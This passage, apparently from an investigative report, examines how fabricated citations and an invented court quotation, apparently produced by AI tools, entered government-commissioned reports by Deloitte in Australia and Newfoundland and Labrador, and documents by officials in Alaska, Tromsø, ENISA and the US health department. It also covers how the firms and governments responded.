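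The Adams replacement has a different title, journal and year from the invented article, and it concerns the structure of an information regulator rather than social security, so it can't be a correction in the ordinary sense. Deloitte introduced it with "Cf" ("compare") and added a second article to help support the sentence. As with some of the MAHA footnotes, Deloitte kept the claim and added a source for it afterward.

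Carney's article exists, but the newspaper questioned whether it supported the report. Deloitte cited it to support a recommendation to rebuild the software in flexible modules, while Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte told DEWR that the conflict was "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided", because modular software would allow more human assessment. Deloitte's argument for modular software is reasonable, but it does not show that Carney made the same argument.

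### The longer list of faults

DEWR staff then checked every reference in both documents. They marked about a third of the final report's roughly 140 references for review. Many of the faults were small, such as an old edition or a misspelt name. But staff also could not find works credited to several people the newspaper had not asked about, including the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford and the software researcher Björn Regnell.

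An unsuccessful search does not prove that a work is invented, and this check was inconsistent. Staff marked an Ombudsman's report as wrongly numbered in some footnotes but passed the same wrong number in others. They mostly checked whether the sources existed and were cited with the right details, and hardly checked whether the sources supported the text.

Two web addresses look as if someone copied them from ChatGPT. The address in footnote 133 is followed by the department's site name and "+2", repeated three times, and the one in footnote 121 has a similar ending with "+10". ChatGPT's search answers label sources this way, and users can copy the labels along with the text. The department's staff recorded footnote 121 as a broken link and footnote 133 as accurate.

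### The invented words of a judge

The newspaper sent a second query on 27 August, about the Amato case. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis", a misspelling of Jennifer Davies, as saying that "the burden rests on the decision-maker" to be satisfied that a debt is owed, and that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence".

Davies's orders contain neither sentence. Deloitte cited them to paragraphs 25 and 26, which do not exist. It also attributed another quotation, from paragraph 9, to paragraph 30. In three places, it gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

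A false court quotation is worse than a false book citation in a review like this. Deloitte's job was to compare the software with the law, which includes judges' rulings, whereas a book on administrative law is commentary that readers are free to reject. If the reviewers get the legal standard wrong, they can fault lawful software or pass unlawful software.

The invented passage was also suspiciously useful. Its second sentence concerns reducing someone's entitlements, which is much closer to what the compliance framework does than the debt in Amato's case. Davies made the orders by consent, meaning that both sides had agreed on the result. Such orders usually contain little general reasoning for later cases to build on, but the invented passage supplied some. The principle is sensible enough, but a DEWR lawyer who cited this authority for it would have been relying on a passage that doesn't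 exist.

### What Deloitte told DEWR in August

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, forwarded the first query to Deloitte on 22 August and asked for an answer by the end of the day. That afternoon Deloitte sent DEWR its planned press statement. In it, Deloitte said that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". But three of the four works in the query did not exist. DEWR declined to approve the statement.

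In a letter that evening, Deloitte confirmed errors but said they were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". It apologised for "any inconvenience caused". Neither the letter nor the planned statement mentioned AI.

The second query showed that the errors extended beyond the footnotes, since the false quotation was in the report's account of the case. Rishniw asked Deloitte to check every reference, citation and related statement, and wanted a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report before sending it.

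### What Deloitte told the Department of Finance

The Department of Finance oversees the panel of approved advisers through which DEWR had hired Deloitte. It spoke to the firm on 25 August and received its account by letter on 2 September. In the letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte described two separate uses of AI.

DEWR knew about one of them. Deloitte had proposed using a language model to help analyse the framework's software code, and DEWR had assessed and approved the proposal. The model ran on DEWR's cloud account.

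The other use came at the end of the project, when Deloitte's staff turned to ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks":

- **The Amato summary:** staff entered a summary they had already prepared and asked for a shorter one.
- **The citations:** staff entered their source list and draft citations, and asked the tool to complete them according to a style guide.

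Deloitte said its investigation had confirmed that these tools produced the citation errors. Staff had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

Deloitte's account is unusually direct evidence of how fabricated citations get into a document. It also describes a narrower use of AI than the press accounts of AI-assisted drafting. Deloitte says a model was used to shorten one text and tidy another, not to write the report or supply sources, and that it added material to both texts.

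The account is plausible for the court case, because a model shortening a summary can easily present a paraphrase as a quotation. It explains the citations less fully. If staff gave the tool a full list of real sources, it is odd that the tool returned an article by Adams that resembles none of them. The word "complete" may be important here, if the draft citations had gaps for the tool to fill. The ChatGPT-style labels in the two web addresses also suggest that someone used the tool to look for sources as well as format them.

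MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Deloitte did not say which model handled the citations or how staff divided the work between MyAssist and ChatGPT.

### DEWR's demands

Deloitte also told Finance that it had advised DEWR of "the nature and cause of the errors". DEWR disagreed. In a letter of 8 September, part of a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised immediately and described the faults as poorly transcribed citations, but had "at no point" told DEWR that AI was the cause.

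Rishniw asked Deloitte to supply corrected documents with a statement for publication on how it had verified the references, to send Finance a written correction, and to repay the contract's final instalment immediately. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte* in November, when the correspondence came out, that Deloitte had corrected its claim. The false claim may have been careless rather than deliberate, since the firm had certainly discussed the errors with DEWR. But it concerned the fact Deloitte had most reason to be embarrassed about, and Finance would have had no reason to doubt it if DEWR had not seen the letter.

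The two departments also had to consider whether the affair was a "significant event". Since 2023, standard federal contracts have required suppliers to report such events, which include matters that could damage the government's reputation. Deloitte told Finance that neither the report nor the press coverage had a material adverse impact of the kind its contract covered. Six days later, Rishniw wrote that the errors created "reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte".

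### The version of 3 October

Deloitte sent the corrected documents on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer. DEWR posted the new report on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) compared it with the original.

They found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen references and footnotes to nonexistent works. A dozen of these had cited the two Crawford books, and two had cited a paper credited to Regnell. Deloitte had also removed the invented quotation and the name "Justice Davis", and rewritten the reference list. Tadros and Karp count three nonexistent academic works, but there are at least four, because DEWR's staff had concluded that the Adams article did not exist either.

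The download page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) understated these changes, describing them as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte's covering letter said the firm had also revised the summary of the Amato case and edited the body of both documents for grammar and structure.

Deloitte first disclosed its use of AI in the new version. According to the revised methodology, the team had used a "tool chain" (a set of connected software tools) based on Azure OpenAI GPT-4o, which DEWR had licensed and hosted. DEWR had approved this system for analysing code. The disclosure that Tadros and Karp quote does not mention MyAssist or the use of ChatGPT on the citations, and Deloitte's covering letter lists only the code tool as an addition to the methodology.

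So Deloitte disclosed the AI use that its client had agreed to, and apparently left out the use that had caused the errors. A reader of the revised report would naturally blame the disclosed tool instead. Reporters had little chance of discovering this in October. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* noted that Deloitte had not given AI as the reason for the errors, and a source told Tadros and Karp that the firm's internal review had linked them to human error and reached no conclusion on AI. Yet Deloitte had told Finance a month earlier that AI tools had produced the errors. DEWR knew this too, but its spokesman would not say whether it thought AI was to blame.

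### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte left its findings and recommendations unchanged. In the corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), it wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the report's substance. DEWR agreed.

Rudge took the new disclosure as a confession and argued that "the core analysis was done by an AI" and that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and inexpert method.

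The correspondence, released after Rudge spoke, supports only part of this objection. The false references did not come from the code analysis, and DEWR had known about the tool Deloitte used for that analysis. But Rudge was right that Deloitte had used generative AI in a central part of the review without telling readers. There is also little public evidence of how well the AI worked. Deloitte told Finance that staff had checked the output of the code tool and of MyAssist, but conceded that these checks had missed errors.

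The main finding has better support outside the report. DEWR had paused some cancellations a year before Deloitte finished, and the Ombudsman separately found that the system had cancelled payments unlawfully. Deloitte also cited interviews and internal documents, which DEWR can see but the public cannot. DEWR's acceptance of the findings is some evidence for them, because the department had little to gain by defending a review that found its own system defective.

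The recommendations and the discussion of legal principles are harder to defend in this way, because the invented books appear mainly in those parts of the report and the Carney article was cited for a specific recommendation. Without the false sources, some of these passages may rest only on Deloitte's own judgement. A client might still find that judgement useful, but DEWR had asked for advice "underpinned by clear evidence".

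Greens senator Barbara Pocock, one of Deloitte's harshest critics in the Senate, said in a press release that the work would not pass a first-year university assessment. In the same release, she still used the report's conclusions to argue that the government should stop suspending payments.

### The refund and the apology

Deloitte repaid the final instalment under the contract, A$97,587, or about 22% of the A$440,000 fee. DEWR would not give the figure when the new version of the report came out, but the Department of Finance disclosed it at a Senate hearing on 8 October.

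The size of the refund does not measure how much of the work was faulty. Rishniw had argued that the last payment was for a final report of professional quality, which Deloitte had not delivered. DEWR therefore had a clear contractual case for recovering that instalment but a weaker one for recovering the rest, especially since it was telling the public that the substance of the review was sound.

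Pocock demanded a full refund. Deborah O'Neill, a Labor senator, called the repayment a "partial apology for substandard work" and said Deloitte had a "human intelligence problem", according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The second phrase fits the correspondence quite well, because although the tools made the errors, Deloitte's staff had received training on checking AI output against the source materials. Anyone who looked for the Centrelink book would have found that it didn't exist.

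At a Senate hearing on 9 October, DEWR's secretary, Natalie James, said that Deloitte had failed to apologise, and the minister, Murray Watt, agreed that it should. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, met James on 14 October and wrote to her the same day. In the letter, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), Gorton accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI. James later clarified her evidence, saying that Deloitte had apologised on 22 August, but only for the inconvenience.

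### Finance's inquiry

Finance officials called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" and admitted they had learned of the errors from the press. On 27 October, Finance put further questions to the firm, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a blog's copy of an Australian Financial Review story. Finance asked how independent Deloitte's investigators had been of the project team, whether other clients had raised similar concerns, and what Deloitte had done to make sure the same errors had not gone undetected in its other work.

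That last question mattered most to the government. DEWR alone had signed almost A$25 million in contracts with Deloitte since 2021, and staff who used AI to finish the citations in one report could have done so in others. Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the previous year. By the time senators returned to the subject on 3 December, Deloitte was facing similar questions about a report for a Canadian province.

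At that hearing, James said she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, though she did not know how many. The partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the firm, according to the newspaper's source. Finance was still considering whether Deloitte had breached the Commonwealth Supplier Code of Conduct, including by its behaviour after the first errors became known. DEWR officials said they could seek more money from Deloitte if it had. Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

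As of early December 2026, the Department of Finance does not appear to have published the outcome. Its February briefing, *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), records no breaches of the code, but only for consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, so it does not clear Deloitte's welfare review. The government has since changed its rules on contracts and AI.

DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026. The current download page, also titled *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, says DEWR made the update "to address identified corrections" but doesn't list them. Deloitte's September review, described as "comprehensive", had evidently not corrected everything.

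## Two Newfoundland and Labrador reports on health staffing and education

In the autumn of 2025, journalists found fabricated citations in two long reports for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. One was an education plan led by two professors, and the other was a health staffing plan by Deloitte.

A Liberal government commissioned and published both reports. Tony Wakeham's Progressive Conservatives (PCs) took office in late October 2025, between the two discoveries, and had to answer for the reports.

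### The Education Accord

Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at the province's Memorial University, led the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and post-secondary education. The plan took 18 months, cost more than C$755,000 and is 418 pages long. It makes 110 "calls to transformation", according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) notes that one of these is for the government to teach students and educators about AI, including its ethics.

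The government released the Accord on 28 August 2025. On 12 September CBC/Radio-Canada, the national public broadcaster, reported that at least 15 of the Accord's citations were to works that do not exist. The government later confirmed this, according to the local broadcaster VOCM (2025). Bernard Davis, the education minister, said the Accord had 450 citations in total, so the known false ones were about 3%.

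Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes one of the CBC's examples, a nonexistent 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that the Accord attributes to the National Film Board. DigiconAsia (2025) reports that some of the false references came from style guides, which use examples labelled as fictitious to show writers how to format references.

A reference copied from a style guide is weaker evidence of AI use than an invented one. A language model could repeat an example from its training text, but a person could also paste one in as a template and forget to replace it. That mistake is unlikely to explain all 15 references.

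### Where the Accord's false references came from

Davis told reporters on 12 September that he did not yet know how the errors had happened, but insisted that AI had played no part. He called it "preposterous" to think that someone had asked an AI tool to write the whole Accord. But the educators in the CBC's story suspected only that AI had fabricated the sources, and Davis could not rule that out without knowing the cause.

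Burke and Goodnough said they did not know where the errors were made, but that the errors must have appeared after they submitted the report. "We can only assume that it happened with the government," they told the CBC, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. Comparing their manuscript with the published version would test this assumption. Wakeham had promised to publish the Accord in full, "not an edited version prepared by the government", but his government does not appear to have done so.

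In late November the education department, now under the PCs, said that the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" were unacceptable and promised strict review of "any application of AI within government". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* took the statement as a hint that the government itself was at fault. The promise only weakly supports that reading, because it was evidently a stock line. The premier's office had used almost the same sentence, as CTV News quotes it, about the report by Deloitte, an outside contractor.

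But the department attributed the references to AI, which Davis had denied. It did not name a tool or a user, or explain how it knew. Aaron Tucker, a Memorial academic who leads a project on the history of Canadian AI, had said he could not tell definitively whether AI was used. AI probably was used, but nobody has established whether the professors' team or government staff used it.

### What the Accord's false references supported

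Davis said the false citations "never impacted the body of the report or any of the recommendations". James LeBlanc, a physicist at Memorial who looked through the Accord, disagreed. He told The Independent that some "really key fundamental statements" had a single fake reference where he would have expected many real ones.

A recommendation could still have support without such a source, because the Accord also drew on 9,000 surveys and input from 400 educators, according to DigiconAsia. Paul Walsh, who heads the province's Autism Society and took part in the consultations, still saw a "very solid core message" in the Accord. But consultation is weak evidence that a given change would improve schools.

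Paul Dinn, then an opposition PC politician, asked in September whether the government was only removing the citations or also finding where the report had used them. A few weeks later he became education minister, and his department hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to review every reference. The department said the errors "will be removed", without specifying what would happen to a sentence that lost its only source.

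Davis had expected to fix the errors by the end of 12 September. Instead, the government took the Accord off its website. In October the education department promised a corrected version within weeks, and in November it promised one for the new year. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one.

### Deloitte's health staffing plan

The province commissioned the Health Human Resources Plan to deal with shortages of nurses and doctors. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) valued Deloitte's contract at C$1.1 million. The province paid just under C$1.6 million, including tax, in eight instalments. The 15% sales tax would explain only about a third of the difference.

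The 526-page plan came out on 29 May 2025. It projects the workforce in 21 health occupations over ten years and makes more than 100 recommendations on keeping and recruiting staff and automating non-clinical work, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). It also recommends exploring AI in hospitals, including a "digital human teammate" that could interact with patients.

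The Registered Nurses' Union criticised the plan that day, long before anyone questioned its references. In *New Plan Fails to Grasp the Full Crisis in Public Healthcare Staffing* (2025), the union welcomed parts of the plan but said the government still did not grasp how bad the shortages were.

Justin Brake, a reporter at the local online outlet The Independent, exposed the false citations on 22 November. Deloitte's refund in Australia had made international news the month before, but the plan was still on the government's website with no mention of AI. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* counted at least four cited papers that did not exist or appeared not to, and described three of them:

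| Cited article | Claim in the plan | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada | Financial incentives cost less than recruiting and training new staff | Martha MacLeod, a listed author, called the citation false and said her team had never done such an analysis |
| The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada | Local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy | Gail Tomblin Murphy, a listed author, said the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other authors |
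| The impact of COVID-19 on respiratory therapist workload and stress levels in Canada | Respiratory therapists in acute care reported more work and stress during the pandemic | The link led to an article on something else, and the journal's owner said the journal had never published the cited one |

The other false citation supported a claim about virtual care.

Losing the article on respiratory therapists does little harm, because the claim it was cited for is uncontroversial. The two cost-effectiveness papers matter more because they were cited to support claims about where a government short of nurses should spend its money.

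### The claim about local recruitment

According to the plan, local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy because the employer does not have to pay for relocation, local recruits are less likely to leave, and recruitment and training can cost less. The plan cites the invented paper in support.

Recruiting locally obviously saves on relocation, with no research needed to show it, but cost-effectiveness also depends on what the employer gets for the money. A sensible measure is the cost per nurse who is still in the job some years later. For example, using made-up figures, recruiting a nurse might cost C$20,000 locally and C$30,000 from abroad. If half of the local nurses and 90% of those from abroad are still there after five years, each nurse retained has cost C$40,000 locally and about C$33,000 from abroad, so local recruitment is less cost-effective even though it costs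 less per recruit. If both groups stay at the same rate, local recruitment is more cost-effective.

Deloitte's claim may well be true, since people with family nearby have a reason to stay. But confirming it requires measurements of how long each group stays, which the invented paper appeared to provide for Canada. Deloitte could have looked for real research, as Tomblin Murphy said that she and some of the other listed researchers had worked on the economics of recruitment and retention.

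The government's summary of the plan's recommendations mentions both local and international recruitment campaigns, so the claim mainly affects how to divide a limited budget between them. The invented paper made Deloitte's opinion on that question look like a research finding.

The claim about incentives has a similar gap. Deloitte wrote that they have "inherent cost savings benefits", but whether they save money depends on the size of the bonus and how many nurses would have left without it. If an employer pays bonuses to ten nurses and only one would otherwise have left, it saves money only if the ten bonuses cost less than replacing that nurse. MacLeod said her team never had the financial data for a cost-effectiveness analysis.

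### What Deloitte admitted

On the day of the story, the health department said it had directed Deloitte to confirm that the citations and the literature review were accurate. According to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*, Deloitte had acknowledged that the four citations were "incorrect" and promised to check the others. The department also said the firm stood by its "conclusions and findings".

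Deloitte Canada issued a statement on 25 November. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson said that AI "was not used to write the report" and was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm was making a few citation corrections, which it said did not affect the findings, and it stood firmly behind its recommendations.

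The evidence of AI use is stronger for the plan than for the Accord, because Deloitte, which wrote the plan, admitted using AI. But Deloitte did not answer when reporters asked what "selectively used" meant, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025).

Deloitte's Australian firm had told officials there that staff used AI to complete draft citations, and the Canadian staff may have done the same. The titles suggest that someone at Deloitte may instead have written a claim before having evidence for it, then given the sentence to an AI tool and asked for a source. The title of the local recruitment paper almost restates the claim it was cited for, and a model asked for such a source would probably produce a title like that.

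Jim Dinn, leader of the province's New Democratic Party (NDP), argued that fabricated facts could change how the government makes decisions (The Independent's *NDP calls for artificial intelligence regulations after errors found*). Yvette Coffey, president of the nurses' union, said that information used in decisions about health workers must be accurate, complete and "assessed by qualified people". She added that the cost of the plan could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year.

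Deloitte has a reasonable defence for much of the plan, since four citations cannot have supported more than 100 recommendations. But it vouched for the findings too early. It stood by them on the day it promised to check the citations, and said three days later that the corrections did not affect them. The firm could know that about the cost-effectiveness claims only after finding real studies that supported them.

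*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports that the health department defended the plan on different grounds in August 2026. The department said the plan's long-term value lies in its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations "in the report summary" did not affect. That is probably right about the model, since a forecast of how many nurses the province will need does not obviously depend on a paper about the cost of recruiting them. But this defence does not cover the plan's recommendations, which Deloitte had stood by. The false citations were not confined to a summary either, as the one on respiratory therapists was on page 207.

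### The revised plan and the question of a refund

By March 2026, Deloitte had revised the plan with "a small number of citation corrections", according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). In its emailed statement, as the news agency reports it, Deloitte does not say what now supports the claim about local recruitment.

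In November, Wakeham called the mistakes unacceptable and said he would discuss with his staff whether to ask for money back. Four months later, the health department was still "reviewing options related to compensation". As of early December 2026, the province does not appear to have announced a refund. The Australian department had demanded repayment of its final instalment 17 days after a newspaper first asked about the references.

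The contract that Deloitte signed in 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, does not mention AI. The province should still be able to seek compensation, because a client can object to invented sources whatever tool produced them. The province has since changed its procurement rules.

Deloitte kept other public work in Canada. The province had already chosen it in June 2025 to review nurse staffing, and Coffey said the continued use of its consultants "raises significant concern". The federal employment department defended a contract worth up to C$1.1 million for Deloitte's advice on deploying AI. Robert Shepherd, a professor of public administration at Carleton University, said he questioned the department's judgement for standing by the contract.

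### Deloitte's part in the government's reply

Internal emails that The Independent later obtained show that the province consulted Deloitte about its reply to the first story. On 20 November 2025, an hour before the reporter's deadline, a communications officer circulated a draft, noting that it had been "approved by" the health minister, Lela Evans, the deputy minister and Deloitte. Less than an hour later, the officer wrote that Deloitte wanted a small edit. Evans was not comfortable with the statement and wrote another, which the department eventually sent.

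The department told Brake that it had consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the citation review. Outsiders cannot check this because both the draft and what appears to be Deloitte's edit are blacked out in the released emails. The note lists Deloitte among those who approved the statement, which suggests that it did more than confirm a timeline, which would have been normal. Jim Dinn said it "smacks of a lack of transparency and a conflict of interest". The Australian department, by contrast, had refused to approve the press statement that Deloitte sent it.

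### The complaint to the accounting regulator

In November 2025, Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, filed a complaint about Deloitte with Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador, which regulates accountants. Bruce alleged that the firm had used AI in bad faith and was "trying to sell a particular path" to the government. The regulator opened an investigation but dropped it without considering the complaint's merits.

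In a letter of 28 May 2026, the regulator explained that the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with it. Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, had no part in the plan, and neither did any of the regulator's members. The work was management consulting, which the regulator does not oversee.

Bruce called this "reputational laundering", because the consultants benefit from the good name of accountants, who must meet stricter standards. Ryan Stack, an accounting professor at Acadia University, agreed that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation, and said firms expanded into consulting partly because it is lucrative and less closely regulated. The government's announcement of the plan named Deloitte Inc. as the author, but according to Bruce, the plan itself used only the shared brand name "Deloitte" until its last page.

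## Fabricated sources in documents of other public bodies

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a survey published by the news site Rest of World by June 2026, describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents. Some lesser-known cases are unusually informative. In the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø, outside auditors established what someone had asked ChatGPT to do, and in Washington a federal judge held false references against the government.

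### A draft on school phones in Alaska

An early case came from Alaska in October 2024, seven months before the MAHA report. Stremple (2024) reported in *Alaska joins growing number of states considering crackdown on cellphones in schools* that the state's education board had just told the education department to write a policy limiting phones during class hours. Within days, Alaska Beacon (2024) revealed that the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had used generative AI to draft the proposed policy. The document cited academic studies that do not exist and did not disclose the use of AI.

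Bishop admitted using AI, but only to "create the citations" for a first draft, according to Techdirt's *ChatGPT Dreams Up Fake Studies, Alaska Cites Them*. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* adds that Bishop said the draft appeared on the state's website because of a technical error. That would explain why the public saw the draft, but at least some of the false information had also reached board members.

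### School closures in Tromsø

On 18 February 2025, the municipality of Tromsø in northern Norway began a public consultation on reorganising its schools and kindergartens. It published a proposal and a background document, *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (2025), which included a chapter on research. Seven of the chapter's sources do not exist, including a supposed University of Stavanger study of centralisation and the efficient use of resources, and a report on kindergarten size credited to NOVA, a real research institute.

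Staff at the University of Tromsø found the errors while preparing the teacher training programme's response to the consultation. They checked the references and told the press, and the municipality learned of the problem on 27 March. It admitted that some sources did not exist and that it had used AI, then stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. The director responsible for schools, Kari Henriksen, stepped down, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*.

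The municipality also hired the consultancy PwC to find out what had gone wrong. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), completed that June, found that the project group had encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier, and that they mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts. Someone had ChatGPT summarise a finished text about school sizes and then asked it for sources, and it supplied references to works that do not exist. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the titles of the false references hint, but do not establish, that Deloitte's staff also added sources after the text was written.

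In Tromsø, a comment in the working document asked before publication whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up properly. PwC blames this partly on the fact that no one person was responsible for quality. The authors told PwC that they started checking the reference list but did not finish. Managers had brought their deadline forward by two days, and most of the senior managers received the documents on a Friday, to be presented the following Monday.

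The municipality had adopted an AI policy in September 2024 that barred staff from assuming AI text was correct. The municipality did not train staff in the policy, and PwC could not tell whether it was in force when the group used ChatGPT. The project's risk assessment listed 21 risks, including local opposition and too little time, but AI was not among them.

PwC concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the municipal council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This reasoning is more convincing for the general direction than for the choice of which schools to close, and PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure. The invented sources also appeared in the chapter on how school size affects quality, which parents would reasonably have consulted when deciding whether to object.

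The local newspaper iTromsø (2026), which broke the story, later won a ruling that chat logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law. It obtained several hundred pages of logs, which it says revealed poor control over the use of ChatGPT. Such logs are much better evidence than the style of a reference. If South Africa's communications department still has its officials' logs, they could show whether ChatGPT invented the references in the draft AI policy or only edited them.

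Another Norwegian municipality, Alver, changed a document on school closures that had cited research articles invented by AI, according to Khrono's *Brukte fiktive forskningsartikler i skolekutt-rapport*.

### Two reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with false sources in October and November 2025. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious because some passages did not make sense to them and many links did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were incorrect, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine Der Spiegel.

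The 26 broken links may not all be invented sources, since osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports* describes them only as broken. ENISA officials gave further evidence of AI use when they conceded that both reports contained numerous hallucinated sources, according to heise's German version, *EU-Cyberagentur nutzt heimlich KI für Berichte*. The agency had not disclosed its use of AI.

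ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Broken links are a problem in reports on cyber threats because readers may need the original source to judge whether a threat concerns them.

### US grant notices on preventing teenage pregnancy

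In June 2026 the US health department, still under Kennedy, cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes that aimed to prevent teenage pregnancy. In two notices, it invited new applications under different rules that required applicants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. One of the notices, from the department's Office of Population Affairs, offered up to $63.4 million. By law, that money is for repeating programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The notice also referred to the department's commitment to "gold standard science".

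Two counties and two organisations sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles cited in the notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two of these appeared to be entirely made up. The other three had not appeared in the journals named, although other journals had published articles with similar titles.

The department used one of these references, to an article on people with overlapping sexual partners, to support the claim that body literacy leads adolescents to make healthier decisions. The title in the reference ends "Among Adolescents", but Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real article studied adults. If so, the false title makes the study seem relevant, much as the words "and children" did in the MAHA report's footnote on screen time.

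Another footnote cites a review of fertility awareness methods, which people use to avoid pregnancy by tracking the menstrual cycle. The department used it as evidence that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. But the title printed in the notice includes the words "effectiveness for avoiding pregnancy", which suggests that the review measured how well the methods prevent pregnancy rather than whether girls remain abstinent.

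On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the policy until a final ruling, in the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In the accompanying opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), he called references of this kind "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the references themselves, as the department does not appear to have admitted using AI. The department did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026).

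Crosscheck overstates the ruling when it says the judge found that the policy was "built" on nonexistent citations. The citations take up one sentence and its supporting note in a 61-page opinion. Cooper objected mainly that the new rules were vague, that they ran counter to the evidence, and that the department had changed course without explaining why. Better references might not have saved the body literacy requirement, because the evidence before the court indicated that no existing pregnancy prevention programme centred on body literacy, so there was apparently no proven programme to repeat.

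Still, US agencies must give reasonable explanations for their decisions, and the false references were part of this one. No court is known to have counted such references against any of the other governments discussed here.

The ruling did not restore the cancelled grants (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*), so HealthDay's phrase "spared for now" is too generous. In mid-September the parties were still arguing over a request to hold the programme's funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

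### Why the number of known cases says little about the total

Reporters, academics and an opposing lawyer exposed the false references in Alaska, Tromsø, the ENISA reports and the US grant notices. Outsiders also exposed those in the South African, Australian and Newfoundland cases and in the MAHA report. Nearly everything known about the problem in government therefore comes from people who chose to check a particular document.

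The number of cases outsiders find depends on how common fabricated citations are and how many documents they check. Suppose, for illustration, that a government publishes 1,000 documents with reference lists in a year. If 5% contain fabricated citations and outsiders check one document in 50, they will expose about one case. If only 0.5% contain them but outsiders check one in five, they will also expose about one, so newspapers would report the same number of scandals even though the problem is a tenth as common.

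Outsiders are also more likely to check documents on disputed subjects, where somebody has a reason to read the footnotes. Many of the exposed documents concern school closures, asylum, welfare payments or children's health. The Tromsø academics were writing a consultation response, and Talmor was suing the department. A technical report that nobody opposes could have a worse reference list and go unnoticed. Checking references also can't expose a document that has none, even if a model invented many of its facts.

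The dates also make a trend hard to establish. Each scandal gives reporters a reason to check other documents, and News24's findings on the Home Affairs white paper emerged within a week of its story on the AI policy. More cases in 2026 than in 2024 could mean that fabricated citations are becoming more common, that more people are looking for them, or both. Systematic studies found a steep rise in academic papers, which makes some increase in government documents likely, but the studies did not measure that increase.

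When an official can't find a cited source and deletes the reference before publication, the public rarely learns of it. The exposed cases therefore show that review failed for those documents, but not how often it works elsewhere.

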